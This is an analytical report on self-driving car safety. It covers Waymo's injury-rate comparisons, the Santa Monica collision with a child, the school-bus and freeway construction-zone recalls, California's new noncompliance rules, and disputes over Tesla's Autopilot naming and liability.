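| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
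| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The percentages imply that Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone can't easily explain the gap, even though three is a small number. If Waymo's long-run figure for the same mileage were nearly nine, the top of the usual 95% range, it would still be about 85% lower than the human figure.

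The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Other drivers probably caused many of the rear-end crashes, but the totals don't show how often a Waymo contributed by braking when the driver behind had no reason to expect it.

Outsiders have checked parts of this research, though Waymo employees wrote much of it. Peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, and *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted a study covering 56.7 million miles, according to Waymo. The company must report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes a list of the reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Waymo describes one of its studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compares its cars with people driving the newest vehicles, as still under review. Quartz (2026) is therefore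 too broad in reporting that the research, including the Swiss Re collaboration, has undergone peer review. The latest totals come from the company's own update.

The comparison also depends on several choices:

- **Unreported crashes.** Police never hear about some human crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the improvement would fall from 82% to 74%. The 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided would become about 510.
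- **Roads and times.** The benchmark leaves out freeways and allows for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It doesn't allow for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. This could make Waymo look better or worse, depending on when its cars are busiest.
- **The human drivers.** The benchmark is the average driver, who crashes more often than the careful and competent driver in the British and UN standards. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with attentive drivers would be useful but says nobody knows how many miles they cover.

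None of these choices seems likely to explain the whole improvement. Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them, at least on the roads they currently use. The record is weaker evidence that they drive as well as a careful person would, and it applies only to Waymo.

Counting serious-injury crashes is also a poor way to detect a recent change. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, and the total number of these crashes appears to have stayed at three. But even if an update had tripled the fleet's own rate of serious-injury crashes at the start of April, there would have been about a one in five chance of none occurring in those three months.

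### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of a school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. A girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right corner hit her and she fell. She then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Federal records also include an earlier Waymo collision with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo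 Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company says the lower speed demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

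The advantage over the model comes from a small difference in timing. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2 metres. The Waymo would therefore have started braking about two metres, or roughly a quarter of a second, earlier. An attentive human could easily take that much longer to react, so Waymo's claim is plausible, but it comes from the company's own model, and Waymo's post doesn't include the data needed to check it.

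According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency's investigation covers whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency expects to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits.

The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before, though the car could also have sped up after leaving the zone. Its recorded speed over the previous few seconds would settle this, but the NTSB's preliminary account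 doesn't include it.

The effect of a lower speed is easier to estimate. When a car brakes steadily over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever speed it starts from. For the Waymo, that amount was

17² − 6² = 253

At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so a Waymo that started braking at the same point would have stopped before it reached her. In the human model, braking reduces the squared speed by 17² − 14² = 93, so an attentive human travelling at 15 mph would still have hit her at about 11.5 mph. That driver could have stopped in time only if travelling at about 10 mph or less.

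These estimates assume that the girl ran out at the same distance in front of the car and that Waymo's rounded speeds are about right. If so, the Waymo did better at 17 mph than an attentive human would have done at 15, but it could have avoided the collision by travelling 2 mph slower. The comparison with NIEON leaves out the possibility of driving slower because it puts the human "in this same situation", including the speed the Waymo had already chosen.

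### Judging by outcomes or by conduct

Waymo defends its car by pointing to the outcome, while NHTSA asks how the car behaved. The two approaches can support different decisions about the same system.

The argument for judging a system by its outcomes is that people most want to prevent injuries. If a city replaced its human drivers with cars that had 82% fewer injury crashes, fewer people would end up in hospital, even if some of the cars drove in ways that annoyed everyone. A regulator who delayed these cars because of one badly chosen speed could leave more people to be hurt by human drivers. People can also measure outcomes without agreeing on what good driving is.

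But outcomes depend partly on luck. If the girl had left her car two seconds later, the Waymo would have passed safely at the same speed, and there would have been no investigation and no entry in the crash statistics, although the driving would have been no better. Most traffic violations, including some that have led to recalls, are missing from these statistics because no crash followed. The injury count also doesn't distinguish a minor injury at 6 mph from one at 14 mph, so it doesn't reflect the benefit that Waymo claims in this case.

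Averages can also hide poor driving in particular places. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a benchmark of 93. A fleet could achieve that by driving extremely well at ordinary junctions but too fast outside schools, where it spends little of its time. Parents would still have good reason to object, despite the low overall figure.

Judging conduct can expose such a problem before anyone gets hurt. Engineers could search the fleet's records for every trip past a school at drop-off time and count how often the car was going too fast to stop for a child who ran out from behind the nearest parked vehicle. They could repeat the count after each software update. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulated tests concentrate too much on avoiding collisions, and proposes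 a framework that also judges careful and competent driving, both in individual situations and across a fleet after deployment.

But somebody has to define the proper conduct first. A rule against hard braking would have penalized the Waymo for the braking that kept the girl's injuries minor. Mobileye's example of the residential street showed that a car can't always drive slowly enough to stop for a hidden child. The case for slowing down is much stronger outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, because the chance that a child will run out is unusually high and driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes only about nine seconds longer. It is harder to decide how slowly a car should drive two blocks away at the same time, or outside the school on a quiet Saturday.

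The Drivership paper described earlier counts driving against a system only if it is both improper and risky. By that test, neither the low impact speed nor the collision itself shows whether 17 mph was proper. A system can choose a poor speed and still react well within the same few seconds. Engineers would then have to correct the speed even if the fleet's injury rate stayed far below the human rate. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the collision.

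## Repairing a driving fault after deployment

If investigators decide that 17 mph was too fast outside the school in Santa Monica, Waymo's engineers will have to find out why the car was going that fast, change the code or the training data, check that the cars don't now drive too slowly past every playground, and show a regulator that the repair works. Waymo has already tried to do all this for the way its cars drive around stopped school buses. It finished installing that repair in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had worked.

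An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. NHTSA does not approve new driving technology before companies use it, the agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). It therefore tends to examine a repair after the whole fleet has received it.

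### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Unlike the rule about double lines, this one requires very little judgment from the driver.

In autumn 2025 a news outlet reported that a driverless Waymo in Atlanta had broken the law on stopping for school buses. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of it and turned left around it. It passed close to children who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said, according to a Reuters report cited by The Autopian, that the car couldn't detect the lights or the stop sign from its angle, and that it drove slowly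 and kept a safe distance from the children.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency wrote in its *PE25013 Open Resume* that other incidents like this one had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, and the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one Austin case, a student had just walked in front of the Waymo and was still crossing the road when the car set off, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

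Waymo's recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known case of the problem to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation for it. In October, engineers looked into why such events were becoming more common.

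They traced the fault to a feature that had previously worked properly. Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, so a car should move if it is blocking a bus from pulling out. In August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way, past the school bus's flashing lights.

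Both aims are sensible, but the software ranked them in the wrong order. The law requires a car to stay stopped for a bus with its stop arm out, while clearing the way for a bus is mostly a courtesy. The wrong ranking may have been harmless for a long time because the software rarely calculated that a waiting car was in the way. A test of the new prediction method alone could therefore have shown better overall accuracy and still missed the fault.

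On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company wrote that its cars would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and that the update also improved their other behaviour around school buses. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair. Since Waymo owned all the cars, it had no customers to notify.

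### The violations continued

Three days after Waymo finished the update, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin.

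Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in December that the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect data on school buses' light patterns in various conditions. That suggests its engineers thought both detection and the order of priority needed work, although Waymo hasn't said what it changed as a result.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty Waymo passing a school bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active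 signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the adjacent lane. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The November update could not have prevented this violation even if it had worked perfectly, because the car had stopped correctly and stayed still until a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could have required a second assistant to agree before a car moves off, since waiting another minute behind a school bus does little harm. It could also have let the software override a "No" whenever the cameras detected flashing lights, but the car presumably sent the question because its software could not identify the lights with confidence.

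The other five vehicles also drove past, which supports Waymo's point that people often break this rule. That doesn't excuse the Waymo, because a careful driver would have waited. A network trained on unfiltered recordings of that street would learn to drive past too, because most of the drivers did.

Two days later another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

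On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing as referring to "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

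NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. If most of the later incidents happened between November and March, the first repair was inadequate but later updates may have worked. NHTSA has not published the total or the dates, so outsiders can't tell. The period after the repair was also several times longer than the period before it. In a hypothetical case with 20 violations in three months of school before the repair and 30 in nine months afterwards, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had halved, which would still be a poor result for a rule that protects children.

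Waymo's count of citations has weaknesses too. The schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and reports it to the police. The first case Waymo found in September 2025 didn't lead to a citation.

### Did Waymo find the whole cause?

Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that the videos don't fit Waymo's explanation that the car stopped properly and then decided it was in the way. In many of them, the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down. Koopman adds that a school bus doesn't move off until it has closed its door and switched off its signals, so a waiting car has no reason to make room for it earlier.

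Other evidence suggests that there was more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By late November, the two school districts had documented 25 incidents. Some of these may not have led to a citation, but if the first Atlanta case did happen in May, it came three months before the software that Waymo blames. The wrong priority also doesn't easily explain why the Atlanta car turned in front of the bus if, as Waymo said, the car couldn't detect the signals.

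Waymo's recall report doesn't state how much of the behaviour was hand-written and how much was learned. The priority-vehicle feature could be either. Its description reads like a rule, with a condition (the car is impeding a bus) and an action (move), but an engineer might describe a learned model's behaviour in the same words. The new prediction method was probably learned, since Waymo relies on large learned models elsewhere, but the company hasn't confirmed it. Koopman suggests that the fault came from a switch to end-to-end learning, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

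The kind of repair possible depends on whether the order of priority was in code or in a network's weights. If it was in code, engineers could swap two rules and check the new order by reading the code. Otherwise, they would have had to retrain the network and then estimate how well it had learned the new behavior.

In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the missing evidence, including videos of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for nearby road users. Where these didn't fully explain a decision, Waymo also had to show whatever else had influenced it. A company can answer such a request more easily if its system has separate parts that produce readable outputs.

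### Repairing code and retraining

Engineers could repair the bus fault in code by adding a rule that keeps the car still if a nearby school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The rule would override everything except avoiding a collision. It would apply in every city, including those where nobody has tested it, and would have no effect when the software detects no such bus. A tester could run it on thousands of recorded encounters and confirm that the planner never moves the car while the rule's condition is true.

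The test doesn't show that the condition will be true whenever it should be. If low sun hides the stop arm from the cameras, the software will treat the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle and drive round it. The condition can also hold a car in place for too long. If a bus broke down with its lights flashing, the car would wait behind it until somebody intervened. Engineers would need an exception for that case, perhaps one that lets the car ask a remote assistant. The pass on 12 January shows how such an exception can fail.

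Retraining can handle cases that the condition misses. Engineers would collect recordings of drivers waiting for school buses in different light and from different angles, and count them more heavily in training. The network might then learn to wait when a bus has stopped beside a group of children, even if its lights are hidden. But it might also learn to wait behind any large yellow vehicle, and the engineers couldn't rule this out by inspecting the network's weights.

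Such a side effect could easily escape notice. In an invented example, a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes one in 1,000, which makes five violations a week. Retraining reduces the rate to one in 10,000, or one violation every two weeks. But the same network also handles a million other situations a week, and retraining adds one new mistake per 100,000 of them, or ten a week. A test that covered only school buses would show violations falling by 90% and miss the new mistakes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, testers would need to try about 300,000 ordinary situations.

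Code is safer in this respect only if its inputs stay the same. As far as Waymo's account shows, the feature for priority vehicles hadn't changed in August 2025. It started to cause violations because another part of the system began sending it different predictions. When a written rule depends on a learned module, engineers have to retest the rule whenever they retrain the module, even if nobody has edited the rule.

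### Showing that the repair worked

Evidence of a large improvement can come quickly, but it takes much longer to show that violations have become very rare. Suppose a fleet passed one stopped school bus in 500 before a repair. If the repair changed nothing, the chance of meeting *n* buses without a violation would be

(499/500)ⁿ

If Waymo's cars illegally passed one stopped school bus in 500, the chance of their meeting 1,500 without a violation would be about 5%. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. If each met two stopped buses on a school day, the fleet would meet 1,500 in about four school days. Showing with the same confidence that the fleet illegally passes fewer than one bus in 10,000 would require about 30,000 encounters without a violation. That would take 75 school days, and children in Austin would be exposed to any remaining fault throughout.

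Supporting Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers requires comparing their violations per school bus encountered. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no rate for people or for Waymo. NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which would provide the number needed to calculate Waymo's rate.

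Koopman makes a rough comparison without it. He divides 24 violations by 200 cars to get 12%, and compares this with the roughly 1% of Austin's drivers who he estimates have passed a school bus. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi drives for much of the day and meets many more buses than a private car does. His other comparison is harder to dismiss. An Austin police official said that about 98% of people cited for passing a school bus in the first semester were not cited again. The fleet received more than 20 citations, although it is in effect one driver because every car runs the same program.

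Koopman thinks Waymo should have treated school buses as outside the conditions in which its cars can drive until it had proved the repair. The district asked Waymo to stop driving for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, which would have cost the company a lot of business. Koopman suggests cheaper precautions, such as avoiding bus stops around their scheduled times. School districts publish these schedules, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars during school runs. These measures would have protected children while the engineers looked for the cause, which makes Waymo's refusal hard to justify.

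Waymo supports further discussion of how recalls should work for self-driving software that companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Waymo has a point, because the rules are designed for replacing a defective part, whereas by November 2026 the company had had a year to change the software again. A violation in February might come from the original fault, a new one or a remote assistant's mistake. But the recall report is also the main public record of what Waymo thought was wrong, and Koopman could test that explanation against the videos only because Waymo had to file the report.

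### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo took the opposite approach when its cars began driving into roadworks. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones, five on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up despite construction signs and police lights ahead.

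The next day Waymo again paused freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). It had also just suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Waymo had filed a recall for flooding two weeks earlier. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, and that every affected car had received an interim remedy. Suspending service was a crude addition to that remedy, but it worked immediately and didn't require anyone to understand the fault.

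Waymo filed the construction-zone recall on 17 June, covering 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim also outranked a more important one. Waymo didn't specify how many of the cars detected the construction zone and entered anyway.

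Waymo blamed the school-bus fault on a single release and corrected it within three months. The construction-zone recall covers software going back to March 2022, so that weakness had probably existed for years and became apparent when driverless cars began using freeways regularly. Engineers can often undo a recent fault by returning to the previous version, but they had no earlier version to return to for the construction-zone fault.

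Waymo began installing the repair on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The amended report of 2 July, also published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and lower speeds when a car detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that has entered one. The lower speed is sensible because it reduces the danger to workers even when the other measures fail.

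The other measures failed. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

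On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo's permit, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing cars that had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

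The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has given no timetable. Any delay in proving the repair now costs Waymo money on California's freeways, whereas in the school-bus case its cars kept driving while NHTSA investigated, so a delay left children at risk.

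Both cases also show that the cars in a fleet can share a mistake in a way human drivers usually don't. A badly signed closure might confuse one human driver in a thousand, but if it confuses Waymo's software, it may confuse every Waymo that arrives until somebody at the company closes that road to the fleet. A repair that works also applies across the fleet, and can correct thousands of cars within two weeks.

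### California's notices of noncompliance

Engineers have to learn of a fault before they can repair it. In San Bruno, police officers stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not cite it because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

The notice must give the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate (California Legislature, 2026). The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, though WheelFront reports a 24-hour limit for serious violations. Engineers can use the time, place and licence plate to find the car's own recording of the event, which makes a notice more useful for repairs than most complaints.

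A notice carries no fine, though critics wanted one. But 20 of Austin's $300 fines would total $6,000, which is unlikely to influence a company of Waymo's size. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit after repeated or serious violations, and November's freeway restriction shows how much more such action can affect a company. The larger weakness is that an officer has to see the violation, whereas most of the evidence about school buses in Austin came from cameras on the buses.

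The new rules also let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Cars already inside have to leave, according to Sierra Daily News. Regulators can impose this written rule on any planner, however the company programmed it. A zone could keep a fleet away from a fire even if the cars can't recognise one, provided officials have time to declare the zone and the company passes it on to the cars.

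### Tesla's red lights and school zones

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes (inquiry PE25012). The agency had 58 incident reports around the time of the school-bus recall, when BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentioned the inquiry. That early count is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs, because a driver who brakes in time may never report it.

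Tesla says that a driver using FSD (Supervised) remains responsible, but software that runs red lights still needs repairing. Each time an owner stops the car from running a light, Tesla could record both the fault and the correct response. Such recordings are close to the training data that DAgger was designed to gather. An owner who brakes for some other reason would produce a misleading example, so someone still has to sort the recordings.

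The repair is likely to be harder than the one in the rolling-stop recall, when Tesla could switch off a written feature, because nobody wrote a feature for running red lights. Engineers would have to find out whether the network missed the light, responded to one meant for another lane, or detected the right light and drove on anyway. They could then add suitable examples or put a written check after the network. The check would help only in the third case, because in the other two it would receive the same wrong information as the network produced.

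On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *DP26010 Open Resume* (2026) estimates that 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. The agency hasn't yet decided whether to grant the petition, so the case is at a much earlier stage than the recall query about Waymo. The allegation concerns cars with the ADS engaged, so Tesla can't argue that a supervising driver was responsible.

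If the allegation is true, the speeding could have several causes. If the car missed the sign, better training images would help. If its map has the wrong hours for the school zone, Tesla could correct the map. If the planner learned to keep up with drivers who ignore the limit, Tesla could retrain it on drivers who slow down, or add code that caps the car's speed whenever a school zone is active. The cap would be easier to verify than the retraining, since a regulator would need only the car's speed records and the hours of the school zone.

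## What riders, buyers and other road users expect

Tesla runs much the same software in its robotaxis, where nobody inside has to watch the road, and in its customers' cars, where the owner must. An owner whose car has handled every junction for a month may forget that they still have to watch. Other people understand the difference but won't ride in a driverless car unless it is far safer than a human driver. Even a car that safe can make a mistake they thought no machine would make.

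### What owners think they have bought

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road. According to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022), 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. The figure was 42% for users of Tesla's Autopilot, a simpler system than FSD, and 12% for users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unaided.

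The study, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, covered about 200 users of each system. That is enough to show that the Nissan drivers differed from the others, though the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain. Autopilot did not come first, which suggests that names are not the main problem. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, and some may conclude that they can take their eyes off the road too. The researchers think system design contributes to such beliefs, but they warn that the three groups of owners also differ in other ways.

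Product names still affect what people expect, especially people who haven't used the systems. An earlier IIHS survey asked more than 2,000 drivers about five names. Drivers were more likely to think "Autopilot" meant they could look away and think about something else than they were with the other names, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*. The American motoring association AAA found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive without any supervision, as Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports.

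Buyers may also expect more convenience than they get. AutoSpies' *Cadillac And Hyundai Lead The Way* reprints 2026 results from the research company J.D. Power, in which hands-free systems had slightly fewer problems than systems that need hands on the wheel (13.8 per 100 vehicles against 14.3) but gave American owners no better an experience. The experience may be no better because letting go of the wheel saves owners little work when they still have to watch the road.

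### The dispute over Tesla's names

Starting in May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing and claimed that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's DMV objected that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still couldn't in February 2026. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* reproduces the DMV's statement.

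The DMV began its case against Tesla's licences in November 2023. Tesla replied that the agency had known about both names for years without objecting. In November 2025 a judge concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV accepted the finding in December but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name before any suspension. Tesla protested that no customer had come forward in the case to complain. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension.

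The lack of complaints is a weak defence, because an owner who wrongly believes the car can drive itself has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Tesla's point about the delay is better, since Tesla had used the names for years before the DMV acted, but the delay doesn't make the names any more accurate.

Tesla had already renamed the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a confusing name because a car that fully drives itself shouldn't need supervision. In October 2026 it renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the old name in the United States. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Germany had called the old name misleading. The change should also help Tesla win approval for the system in Europe, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease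 Europe Regulators* (2026).

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Electrek.

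At trial, Tesla stressed that the driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company had asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision. Angulo and Benavides's estate answer that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

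McGee's recklessness doesn't rule out a defect, and the jury evidently thought both had contributed. It is harder to decide how much a manufacturer must do about careless drivers. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict improperly punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). That argument is less convincing because the product may contribute to the carelessness. The IIHS survey suggests that drivers do more of the wrong things when such a system is on, and a company that knows this can design for it, for instance by checking where the driver is looking.

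The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million on the figures above. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The case concerns a 2019 car with Autopilot, so it is poor evidence of how well FSD drives now.

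### Promised dates

Companies also raised expectations by giving dates for cars that would need no driver at all:

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022, and Ford had not launched such a car |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its service in the first two years of production | Waymo's construction-zone recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles |
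| Elon Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began robotaxi rides in 2025, and NHTSA's school-zone inquiry in October 2026 concerned about 1,000 vehicles |

In an AAA survey that Insurance Journal reported in March 2019, 55% of Americans thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. With about three years left, robotaxis operate in a limited number of cities and most new cars still need a driver.

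Some of this was salesmanship, but early progress also makes the work look nearly finished. A car can learn to follow lanes and stop at lights fairly quickly because it does both on every trip. The remaining faults occur in situations for which engineers have few recordings and no rule, so another year of work may produce much less visible improvement than the last.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

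In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) developed a way to measure how much safety people demand without asking them to name a figure. They surveyed 499 people in China. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent later used the method on 549 people in South Korea.

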